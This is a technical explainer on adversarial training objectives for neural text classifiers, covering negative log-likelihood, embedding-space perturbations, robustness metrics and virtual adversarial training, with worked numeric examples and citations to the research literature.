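# Adversarial training objectives for text classifiers built on negative log-likelihood

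## Negative log-likelihood, word embeddings and adversarial examples

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or a topic for a news story. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train such a network on correctly labeled texts, adjusting the parameters to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative log-likelihood. Adversarial training supplements or replaces it with the loss on inputs altered to make the classifier fail.

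Attacks on text classifiers date back to spammers who began evading email filters in the early 2000s, according to *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of such attacks. These evasion attacks try to change a classifier's prediction through minor edits that keep the meaning of the text. Free attack software and the practice of building many classifiers on the same few pretrained models have since made them much easier.

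### From words to a loss

Neural networks compute with real numbers, so a text classifier must first convert words to numbers. It stores a table with one row for each word (or word piece) in its vocabulary. Each row is that word's embedding, a vector of real numbers. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which brought adversarial training to text, used embeddings of 256 numbers for IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews. The average IMDB review has 239 words, so its embeddings placed end to end form a single vector of about 61,000 numbers, written $s$ below.

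An encoder then condenses $s$ into a summary of the whole text. A recurrent network reads the embeddings in order and updates a running state at each word. Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update, and classified from its final state. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, instead averaged the LSTM's outputs over all the words. A transformer, the design behind the pretrained language model BERT, lets every position use information from every other position at once. The definitions below hold for any of these encoders, provided that the output is differentiable with respect to the embeddings.

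From the summary, a last layer computes one score $f_k$ for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

With only two labels, a single score $z$ is enough. The probability of label 1 is the logistic function of the score, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Training should make the correct labels probable. For $N$ texts with embeddings $s_n$ and correct labels $y_n$, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the classifier gives to all the correct labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Dividing by $N$ gives the negative log-likelihood, in the form that Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, among others, use as their starting point:

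$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n; \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. A text contributes nothing if its correct label gets probability 1. It contributes 0.693 at probability 0.5 and 2.303 at probability 0.1, and the contribution grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Confident mistakes are therefore expensive.

Much of the literature calls this loss cross-entropy. The cross-entropy between a target distribution $q$ and a prediction $p$ is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. When a text has a single correct label $y$, the target puts all its probability on $y$, so $q_y = 1$ and every other $q_k = 0$. The sum then reduces to $-\log p_y$, the negative log-likelihood for that text. The two quantities differ only when the target spreads its probability over several labels.

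### The gradient with respect to the input

Take a text of one word whose embedding is $s = (1.0, 0.5)$, and a classifier with no encoder at all, only weights $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and no bias (no constant added to the score). The correct label is 1. Then

- the score is $z = 0.6 \times 1.0 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0$;
- the probability of the correct label is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$;
- the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$.

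How would the loss change if the embedding were slightly different? The chain rule gives the answer in two factors. Raising the score changes the loss at the rate $p - 1 = -0.269$, and moving the embedding changes the score at the rates in $w$. Multiplied together, they give the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding:

$$\nabla_s L = (p-1)\,w = -0.269 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.161, -0.215).$$

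Both entries of the gradient are negative, so raising either coordinate of the embedding lowers the loss. For example, raising the first coordinate from 1.0 to 1.1 gives a score of 1.06 and lowers the loss by 0.016 to 0.297, which matches the estimate from the gradient.

The gradient that updates the parameters measures how the loss changes when the weights change and the text stays fixed. This gradient, $\nabla_w L = (p-1)\,s = (-0.269, -0.134)$, is a multiple of the embedding, whereas $\nabla_s L$ is a multiple of the weights. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to $\nabla_w L$. A step of size 1 takes them to (0.869, 0.934) and lowers the loss to 0.233, and the new weights then apply to every text the classifier sees. An attacker cannot change the weights, so he moves the embedding along $\nabla_s L$, which raises the loss on this one text.

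Word embeddings are usually parameters, so ordinary training also uses the gradient of the loss with respect to them. A training step changes the word's row in the embedding table to decrease the loss, which affects every text that contains the word. An adversarial perturbation changes the embedding to increase the loss, and it applies to only one occurrence of the word in one text.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the input gradient in this way on image classifiers. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backward through a network layer by layer, computes this gradient with little computation. They also analyzed logistic regression, where the gradient's direction depends only on the weights and the label. In a network with an encoder, the direction varies from text to text, and the gradient describes the loss accurately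 only near the point where it is computed.

### Adversarial examples and the label that must not change

An adversarial example is an input perturbed to raise the classifier's loss while its correct label is meant to stay the same. The perturbation can be a vector added to the embeddings or an edit to the text. Adversarial training minimises the adversarial loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of the correct label given the perturbed input.

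Researchers who study attacks usually require more than a higher loss. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful example as one that achieves the attacker's goal, commonly a wrong prediction, and also satisfies constraints on meaning, grammar, the number of changed characters or how suspicious the text looks. For the one-word text, the prediction stays correct as long as the probability of label 1 exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a loss below 0.693. A perturbation that raises the loss from 0.313 to 0.6 therefore leaves the prediction correct, but it is still useful for training because it nearly doubles the loss.

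Alzantot and colleagues give a pair of reviews that meets the stricter standard, since readers would still recognize the altered version as negative. The original review describes terrible acting and a terrible plot, and their LSTM classified it as negative with 78.0% confidence. They replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", and the prediction became positive with 59.8% confidence. The loss on the correct label rose from 0.25 to 0.91.

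The definition depends on that last condition, because if an edit turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, a classifier that changes its prediction has made no mistake. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls this requirement label preservation and treats it as one of the main difficulties in generating adversarial text. The researchers trained a network to write the altered reviews and found that it tended to reverse the sentiment outright, so they set a less decisive target of 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative instead of 1.0 and 0.0.

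Label preservation matters for training as much as for attack, because nobody relabels the perturbed inputs by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to requesting labels for new points from a labeller who copies the label of a nearby point. If the copied label is wrong, minimising the adversarial loss trains the classifier to make an error. Barham and Feizi call this problem label inversion when there are two labels, and they explain the limit on perturbation size as a guard against it.

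Preserving a text's meaning is the usual way to preserve its label, but it doesn't always work. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Why text is harder than images

Small changes to an image's pixels rarely change its correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees the same picture. Text can't be changed imperceptibly in this way. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the widely used attack library TextAttack, points out that two texts no reader could tell apart are the same text.

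Words are also discrete, so a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be brightened slightly. Miyato and colleagues avoided this problem by perturbing the embeddings, where small changes make sense and gradients exist. However, the perturbed vector is usually not the embedding of any word. Barham and Feizi's vocabulary for IMDB has 87,008 words, but their embeddings are isolated points in a continuous space of many dimensions. Nearly every step away from one of them ends between words, and nobody can read the result to check whether its label is still correct.

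Moving to the nearest real word can still change a text's meaning. In the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", although the two words express opposite sentiments. They attribute this to the model's pretraining as a language model, which gives the two adjectives similar embeddings because they can precede the same nouns. A short distance between embeddings is therefore weak evidence that a swap is harmless, and a single swap can be enough to reverse a text's sentiment.

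This problem occurs in real attacks. Morris and colleagues reproduce a film review that praised a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed synonyms, changed these phrases to "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. It is hard to call the classifier wrong. Experiments with human readers are needed to measure how often attacks produce such cases, and that frequency affects every robustness figure obtained with those attacks.

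### Three measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test text. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after a specified attack tries to alter them. Attack success rate is the share of attempted texts on which the attack reaches its goal. The last two have different denominators, so they don't generally sum to one, though people often assume they do.

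TextAttack's documentation gives results for DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, against an LSTM classifier for film reviews. The classifier got 43 of 200 reviews wrong before any attack, which left 157 to attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of these and failed on 29. Accuracy under attack is therefore 29 out of 200, and the attack's success rate is 128 out of 157. The table compares this result with that of an invented classifier that is much less accurate before any attack.

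| | TextAttack's LSTM | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 200 | 200 |
| Correct before the attack | 157 | 100 |
| Fooled by the attack | 128 | 75 |
| Still correct | 29 | 25 |
| Clean accuracy | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Attack success rate | 81.5% | 75.0% |

The hypothetical classifier looks more robust by success rate but less robust by accuracy under attack. Both figures are correct, because accuracy under attack also depends on clean accuracy. When all three measures come from the same texts, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

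*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) includes only texts that were classified correctly before the attack, so that clean accuracy does not confound the comparison. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, instead divide by the number of adversarial samples generated, which can differ from the number of texts if an attack produces several candidates for each. A success rate therefore means little unless its denominator is stated.

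Both robustness measures depend on the attack as well as the classifier. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on AG News, a collection of short news texts, and reached a clean accuracy of 94.5%. Accuracy fell to 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under another attack, BERT-Attack. They limited the attacks to changing at most 30% of the words in a text. A looser limit or a more thorough search could only have found more failures, so accuracy under attack is an optimistic estimate of the classifier's accuracy against the worst permitted edit.

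### Two purposes of adversarial training

Developers use adversarial training for two reasons. The first is to improve generalisation, meaning accuracy on new text that nobody has tampered with, which is measured by clean accuracy. Used this way, adversarial training is a form of regularisation, a method that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. The second reason is to defend against someone who deliberately supplies altered inputs, and this is measured by accuracy under attack.

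Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced error on both unaltered and adversarial images. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, it cut the error on unaltered test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. For a larger network of the same kind, it cut the error on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Regularisation and defence are easier to separate for text, because an attacker types words and cannot add a vector to an embedding. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method exclusively as a regulariser and said that they no longer intended it as a defence. This was sensible given what they had tested, but it left open whether such training might also help against real edits. Li and colleagues later ran word-substitution attacks against classifiers trained with bounded embedding perturbations, a technique that earlier researchers had developed mainly for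 generalisation, and found that it improved robustness as well.

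## Adding a worst-case term to the negative log-likelihood

The worst-case term came to text from image classification. Szegedy and others had already trained networks on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images, but finding each adversarial image required a constrained search that took too much computation for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that needs only one gradient. This made it practical to generate new adversarial images against the current network at every training step. Miyato and colleagues moved the perturbation from pixels to word embeddings and otherwise kept most of the design.

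### The objective and its inner maximisation

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_n;\theta).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, the second is the adversarial loss on the perturbed embeddings $s_n + r_n$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second. Each $r_n$ is the allowed perturbation that makes the correct label least probable:

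$$r_n = \underset{\|r\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\min}\; \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r;\hat\theta).$$

Here $\|r\|$ is Euclidean length, so the allowed perturbations fill a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the text's embeddings, and $\hat\theta$ is a copy of the current parameters that stays constant during the search. Minimising the log-probability of the correct label is the same as maximising the loss, so this search is the inner maximisation.

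Miyato and colleagues added the two losses with equal weight, without a coefficient $\lambda$, and on their poster they tell readers to "just add" the new term to the negative log-likelihood. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues included $\lambda$ in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) but set it to 1 in all their experiments.

### The one-step perturbation

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a typical neural network. The usual way around this is to replace the log-probability with its linear approximation near $s$. Let $g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s;\hat\theta)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label. Then

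$$\log p(y \mid s + r;\hat\theta) \approx \log p(y \mid s;\hat\theta) + g\cdot r.$$

Only the last term depends on $r$, so the problem is now to make $g \cdot r$ as negative as possible with a vector no longer than $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot r$ is never below $-\|g\|\,\|r\|$, and therefore never below $-\epsilon\|g\|$. It reaches that bound when $r$ points exactly against $g$ and has the full length $\epsilon$:

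$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Sato and colleagues take the gradient of the loss, which is $-g$, so their formula has no minus sign but gives the same vector. If $g$ is zero, the formula is undefined and an implementation has to set $r$ to zero.

In the one-word example, $s = (1.0, 0.5)$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the gradient of the loss was $(-0.161, -0.215)$. So $g = (0.161, 0.215)$, with length 0.269, and $\epsilon = 0.5$ gives $r = (-0.3, -0.4)$. The perturbed embedding is $(0.7, 0.1)$, whose score is 0.5. The probability of the correct label falls from 0.731 to 0.622 and the loss rises from 0.313 to 0.474. Other perturbations of the same length do less harm:

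| Perturbation | Direction | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| (−0.3, −0.4) | against $g$ | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| (0.4, −0.3) | perpendicular to $g$ | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | along $g$ | 1.5 | 0.201 |

Random noise is a poor substitute for the worst-case perturbation because, in high dimensions, a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to $g$. The embeddings of an average IMDB review have about 61,000 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and $g$ is typically around 0.004. To first order, random noise changes the loss by about 0.4% as much as the worst perturbation of the same length, and half the time it lowers the loss. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random noise of size $\epsilon$ on every pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images. Miyato and colleagues ran a similar control on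 IMDB, and every adversarial variant had a lower test error than every random one.

The shape of the allowed set also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately. Under that limit, the perturbation that most increases a linear approximation of the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sign of each entry of the loss gradient, a formula they named the fast gradient sign method. For the one-word text it gives $(-0.5, -0.5)$, which lowers the score to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.554. Part of the extra increase in loss comes from the vector's length, which is 0.707, so an $\epsilon$ for one norm can't be compared directly with an $\epsilon$ for another.

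For text, a single ball covers all the words together. Sato and colleagues give the perturbation of the word at position $t$ as $-\epsilon\, g^{(t)}/\|g\|$, where $g^{(t)}$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to that word and $\|g\|$ is the length of the gradient over the whole text. The words that most affect the prediction therefore move the furthest. The pseudocode of Barham and Feizi divides by each word's own gradient length instead, although their equations don't. Taken literally, it would move every word by the full $\epsilon$, and a review of 239 words would move about 15 times as far in total. Before copying a value of $\epsilon$ from a paper, it is worth checking whether it limits each word or the whole text.

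### When one step is exact

For a linear classifier with two labels, the one-step perturbation is the worst case. The loss depends on the embedding only through the score $w\cdot s$, and when the correct label is 1, the loss rises as the score falls. The worst perturbation is therefore the one that lowers the score most, $-\epsilon w/\|w\|$, whatever the curvature of the loss. The gradient $g$ is a positive multiple of $w$, so the formula gives this vector. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point for logistic regression and the sign method.

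The argument fails even for a linear classifier if there are three or more labels. Each wrong label has its own direction that raises its score relative to the correct label's, and $g$ is an average of these directions weighted by the current probabilities. As the embedding moves, these probabilities change, and so does the best direction.

In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, so a long step can miss the worst perturbation or even lower the loss. This becomes more likely as $\epsilon$ grows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained image classifiers on one-step examples and found that for small $\epsilon$ these examples came close to what a longer search would find. For large $\epsilon$ the networks overfitted to the narrow set of one-step examples, did badly on unaltered images, and had no resistance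 to an attack of several steps. The usual remedy is to take several ascent steps, which requires more computation per training step.

### One training step

With the one-step formula, an update of the classifier runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled texts (64 at a time for IMDB in Miyato and colleagues' experiments) and look up their embeddings. Apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero. Miyato and colleagues found that perturbing after dropout worked best.
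2. Run the classifier on these embeddings and compute the ordinary loss.
3. Backpropagate the loss to the embeddings to get $g$ for each text, and form $r = -\epsilon g/\|g\|$.
4. Treat $r$ as a fixed list of numbers, add it to the embeddings, run the classifier again and compute the adversarial loss.
5. Add the two losses, compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the parameters, and update the parameters.

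A single backward pass can compute both $g$ and the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss, so the update takes two forward and two backward passes, about twice the computation of ordinary training.

For the one-word text, the parameter gradient of the ordinary loss is $(-0.269, -0.134)$, as before. The gradient of the adversarial loss is $(0.622 - 1)\,(s + r) = -0.378 \times (0.7, 0.1) = (-0.264, -0.038)$. With $\lambda = 1$ their sum is $(-0.533, -0.172)$, so a step of size 1 moves the weights from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(1.133, 0.972)$ and lowers the ordinary loss to 0.181.

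The old perturbation $(-0.3, -0.4)$ now produces a loss of 0.344, but it is no longer the worst one. The weights have changed direction, so the worst perturbation is now $(-0.379, -0.326)$, with a loss of 0.349. The difference is small after one step but accumulates over thousands, so each update recomputes $r$.

### Why no gradient flows through the perturbation

The perturbation $r$ depends on the parameters because $g$ does. Strictly applying the chain rule in step 5 would therefore include a term for how $r$ changes with the parameters. Miyato and colleagues leave this term out by using a constant copy of the parameters, $\hat\theta$, in their formula, so that backpropagation does not continue through $r$. Programmers usually call this operation a stop-gradient.

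One reason to treat $r$ as a constant when differentiating is to save computation, since $r$ is itself built from a gradient and the omitted term therefore involves second derivatives. The better reason is that this term is zero when $r$ is the true worst case. If a small change in the weights turns the worst direction slightly, the perturbation moves along the surface of the ball. At a maximum, this movement doesn't change the loss to first order, so it contributes nothing to the derivative. In the one-word example, when $w$ turns, $r = -\epsilon w/\|w\|$ moves at right angles to $w$, which leaves the score unchanged.

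Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of a maximum as the gradient of the original function, evaluated at the maximising point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) applies the theorem to adversarial training but notes that it does not strictly hold in practice, because training solves the inner maximisation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues give the same reason and add that some common network components are not smoothly differentiable. In their experiments, training with these gradients still reduced the adversarial loss steadily.

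A bad inner solution can stop training too early, however. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example with one parameter $\theta$, currently 1, and the loss $\max(\theta x, 0)^2$, where the adversary may choose any $x$ between −1 and 1. The worst choice is $x = 1$, where the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 2. But the loss is flat in $x$ at $x = 0$, and if the search stops there, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Training would then stop immediately, even though the worst-case loss is 1 and could be reduced to 0.

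Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiating through the adversarial perturbation. Their sign method gave no gradient to propagate, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. They therefore switched to perturbations that vary smoothly with the parameters, such as the scaled gradient, so that training could anticipate the adversary's response. The regularising effect was much weaker. They suggested that these perturbations might be easier to resist, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra gradient term. But it also gives no reason to compute the second derivatives that this term requires.

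### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

Pixels have a fixed range, but embeddings are parameters, and training can change their scale. Training can therefore reduce the adversarial loss without making the classifier more stable. In the one-word example, multiplying the embedding by 10 gives $(10, 5)$, and dividing the weights by 10 gives $(0.06, 0.08)$. The score is still 1.0, and if every other embedding grows by the same factor, the classifier gives the same predictions on every text. A perturbation of length 0.5 now lowers the score only to 0.95, so the adversarial loss drops from 0.474 to 0.327.

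Miyato and colleagues block this shortcut by normalising the embeddings. If $v_k$ is the embedding of word $k$ and $f_k$ is the word's frequency in the training texts, the classifier receives

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j\,(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2,$$

with the operations applied to each coordinate separately. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 multiplies the numerator and the denominator by 10, and $\bar v_k$ stays the same. The perturbation comes after normalisation, so $\epsilon$ keeps its meaning throughout training. Normalisation had little effect by itself: without adversarial training, the IMDB error rate was 7.33% before it and 7.39% after.

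Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when they perturbed the hidden layers of image networks. When nothing limited the size of the hidden values, training made them very large, which reduced the relative size of the perturbation. They concluded that perturbing the input was usually better. For text, the embeddings take the place of the input, but they can grow as hidden values do, so their size needs an explicit constraint.

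Normalisation also makes it possible to judge the size of $\epsilon$. Each of the 256 coordinates has variance 1, so a word's embedding typically has a norm of about 16, and the whole vector for an average IMDB review has a norm of about 247. Miyato and colleagues reported that $\epsilon = 5.0$ worked very well on IMDB, and Sato and colleagues used the same value. This moves the vector for an average review by about 2% of its norm.

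### The adversarial loss as a penalty on the gradient

Substituting the one-step perturbation back into the linear approximation shows what the second term of the objective does. Since $g\cdot r = -\epsilon\|g\|$, the adversarial loss on one text is

$$-\log p(y\mid s+r;\theta) \approx -\log p(y\mid s;\theta) + \epsilon\,\|g\|.$$

To first order, the adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus $\epsilon$ times the length of the input gradient. Minimising it favours classifiers whose predictions change slowly around the training texts. In the example, the approximation gives $0.313 + 0.5\times 0.269 = 0.448$, while the true value is 0.474. The direction of the perturbation was exact, but the estimate of its effect is too low because the loss curves upward as the score falls. The error shrinks roughly with the square of $\epsilon$, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the estimate is 0.340 and the true loss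 is 0.341.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the penalty generally uses the dual of whichever norm limits the perturbation. For the sign method, this dual is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A proposition in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) gives the same decomposition for the expected loss, with a remainder that shrinks faster than $\epsilon$ as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. The penalty is much older than adversarial training. Drucker and LeCun proposed a version called double backpropagation in 1991 to improve generalisation.

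The approximation was close in convolutional networks that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Networks trained with a gradient penalty had nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability as networks trained on adversarial examples at matching strengths. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found a larger gap on ImageNet, which has larger images. A transformer trained with only a gradient penalty kept 51.58% accuracy under a standard attack, compared with 56.12% for the best adversarial training. The penalty needed 60% of the computation of a three-step version of adversarial training. Both experiments used very small changes to pixels, so they make the approximation credible for small perturbations but don't show how well it holds for an LSTM reading a long review at $\epsilon = 5.0$.

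In practice, the gradient penalty and one-step adversarial training can use almost the same code. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) estimates the gradient's length by taking a short step along the normalised gradient, which is treated as a constant during backpropagation, and dividing the rise in loss by the length of the step. One-step adversarial training also computes the loss before and after such a step. The gradient penalty squares the estimated length, whereas adversarial training adds the loss after the step directly to the objective.

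The penalty differs from weight decay, which adds the size of the weights to the loss. For the linear classifier, the exact adversarial loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(z - \epsilon\|w\|)})$, where $z$ is the unperturbed score. The size of the weights appears inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident. With weights of the same length, the perturbation adds 0.161 to the loss at a score of 1.0 but only 0.004 at a score of 5.0, while weight decay adds the same amount in both cases. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on handwritten digits with adversarial training at $\epsilon = 0.25$, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set.

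### Weighting the clean and adversarial terms

Researchers have used the worst-case loss in three ways. Miyato and colleagues add it to the clean loss, and Sato and colleagues and Barham and Feizi include a coefficient $\lambda$ in the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues average the two losses with weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. Mądry and colleagues minimise the worst-case loss alone, which is a pure min-max objective. The table gives each objective for a single text with loss $\ell$ and adversarial loss $\ell_{\text{adv}}$. Its last column uses the running example with $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

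| Objective | Formula | To first order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\ell + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$ | $(1+\lambda)\,\ell + \lambda\epsilon\|g\|$ | 0.787 |
| Average | $\alpha\,\ell + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{adv}}$ | $\ell + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon\|g\|$ | 0.394 |
| Pure min-max | $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ | $\ell + \epsilon\|g\|$ | 0.474 |

Dividing the sum by $1+\lambda$ gives the average with $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$, so the two objectives have the same minimizers. For example, $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$. The difference in scale still affects the size of plain gradient steps and the balance with any other penalty in the loss. The pure objective is the case $\alpha = 0$, which the rescaled sum approaches as $\lambda$ grows.

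For small perturbations, changing the weight has much the same effect as changing $\epsilon$. An equal-weight average at some $\epsilon$ has the same first-order penalty as the pure objective at half that $\epsilon$. In the running example, the average at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is 0.394 and the pure objective at $\epsilon = 0.25$ is 0.387. It therefore makes sense to fix one and tune the other, as Miyato and colleagues did when they kept equal weights and adjusted $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ throughout because their first guess worked well enough.

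The choice matters more when $\epsilon$ is large compared with the distance between texts that have different labels. Take an embedding with a single coordinate, a positive text at 0.2, a negative text at −0.2 and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The classifier has one weight and no bias. Any positive weight labels both texts correctly, but a perturbation of 0.5 can move either text across the boundary, and a larger weight increases the worst-case loss. The pure objective is therefore lowest at a weight of zero, where both labels get probability 0.5 for every text. The weighted sum has the same solution whenever $\lambda$ is at least 2/3. Below that value, the best weight is positive. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is about 1.2, which gives both texts the correct label but leaves them open to attack.

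Raising $\lambda$ or lowering $\alpha$ therefore makes the classifier fit the original texts less closely but makes it more stable around them. Mądry and colleagues saw both mild and extreme forms of this tradeoff in image classifiers. A large network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after min-max training, with the latter falling to 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Small networks that were accurate after ordinary training sometimes predicted the same class for every input when trained against the same kind of attack.

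The argument for accepting this tradeoff is that a low worst-case loss guarantees a correct prediction. With two labels, a text whose true worst-case loss is below 0.693 keeps its correct prediction under every allowed perturbation. The one-word text has a worst-case loss of 0.474, and no perturbation shorter than 1.0 can change its predicted label. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and a one-step search in a deep network gives only a lower bound on it. A low value may just mean that the search failed.

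### A regulariser by design

Miyato and colleagues offered their method as a regulariser, not a defence, and claimed no such guarantee. In keeping with this aim, they chose $\epsilon$ by performance on a validation set, whereas a defender would want it to reflect what an attacker can do.

The small size of the ball supports their caution. After normalisation, the vectors of two words drawn at random from the training texts are typically about 23 apart, while the perturbation budget for an entire review is 5.0. Near-synonyms are closer than 23, but Barham and Feizi observed that even at the best settings, the perturbed vectors usually stayed nearer to the original word than to any other. A classifier's stability inside such a ball is therefore little direct evidence of how it behaves when someone replaces a word.

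Adversarial training changes what the classifier learns about words. "Bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good" in the baseline model, the sixth after training with random noise, and the nineteenth after adversarial training. If two words with opposite sentiment are close together, a small perturbation can move one most of the way to the other, which the adversarial loss penalises.

The improvement is limited because the adversarial loss needs the correct label, so it can only use labelled texts. On IMDB, Miyato and colleagues found that the classifier overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations, with its adversarial loss on the test reviews starting to rise late in training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found something similar with images, where gradients shrank on the training set but grew on the test set.

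## Penalising changed predictions instead of wrong labels

Unlabelled text is much easier to get than labelled text. IMDB has 25,000 labelled training reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones. For Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short snippets from film reviews, Miyato and colleagues added 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon reviews to 9,596 labelled examples. Virtual adversarial training can use unlabelled text because it penalises any change in the classifier's prediction under perturbation, whether or not the prediction was right. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) derives the method and tests it on images. The text version applies it to word embeddings.

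### The objective

The KL divergence between two distributions over labels is $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Virtual adversarial training minimises

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{N'}\sum_{n=1}^{N'} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s_n;\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_n+r_n;\theta)\big],$$

$$r_n = \underset{\|r\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot\mid s_n;\hat\theta)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid s_n+r;\hat\theta)\big].$$

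Here $N'$ is the total number of labelled and unlabelled texts, while $L$ still covers only the labelled ones. As before, $\hat\theta$ is a constant copy of the parameters, so no gradient flows through the clean prediction or through $r_n$.

Minimising the KL term is the same as minimising an adversarial loss whose labels come from the classifier itself. Ideally, the classifier's prediction on the perturbed text would match the true distribution of labels for that text, but nobody knows that distribution. Adversarial training instead uses a target with all its probability on the given label. Virtual adversarial training uses the classifier's own current prediction, and "virtual" refers to these stand-in labels. The cross-entropy between this stand-in target and the prediction on the perturbed text equals the KL divergence plus the target's entropy, which is constant, so minimising one also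 minimises the other.

A classifier that gives every text the same prediction has a KL term of zero, so the term is useless without some labelled texts. When combined with them, it moves the decision boundary away from regions with many texts, because the divergence is large near the boundary, where predictions change quickly. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues show this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training the classifier gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and later it gave each cluster the label of its few labelled members. The penalty works only if texts with different labels form separate clusters. If the true boundary runs through a region with many texts, the penalty moves the learned boundary to the wrong place.

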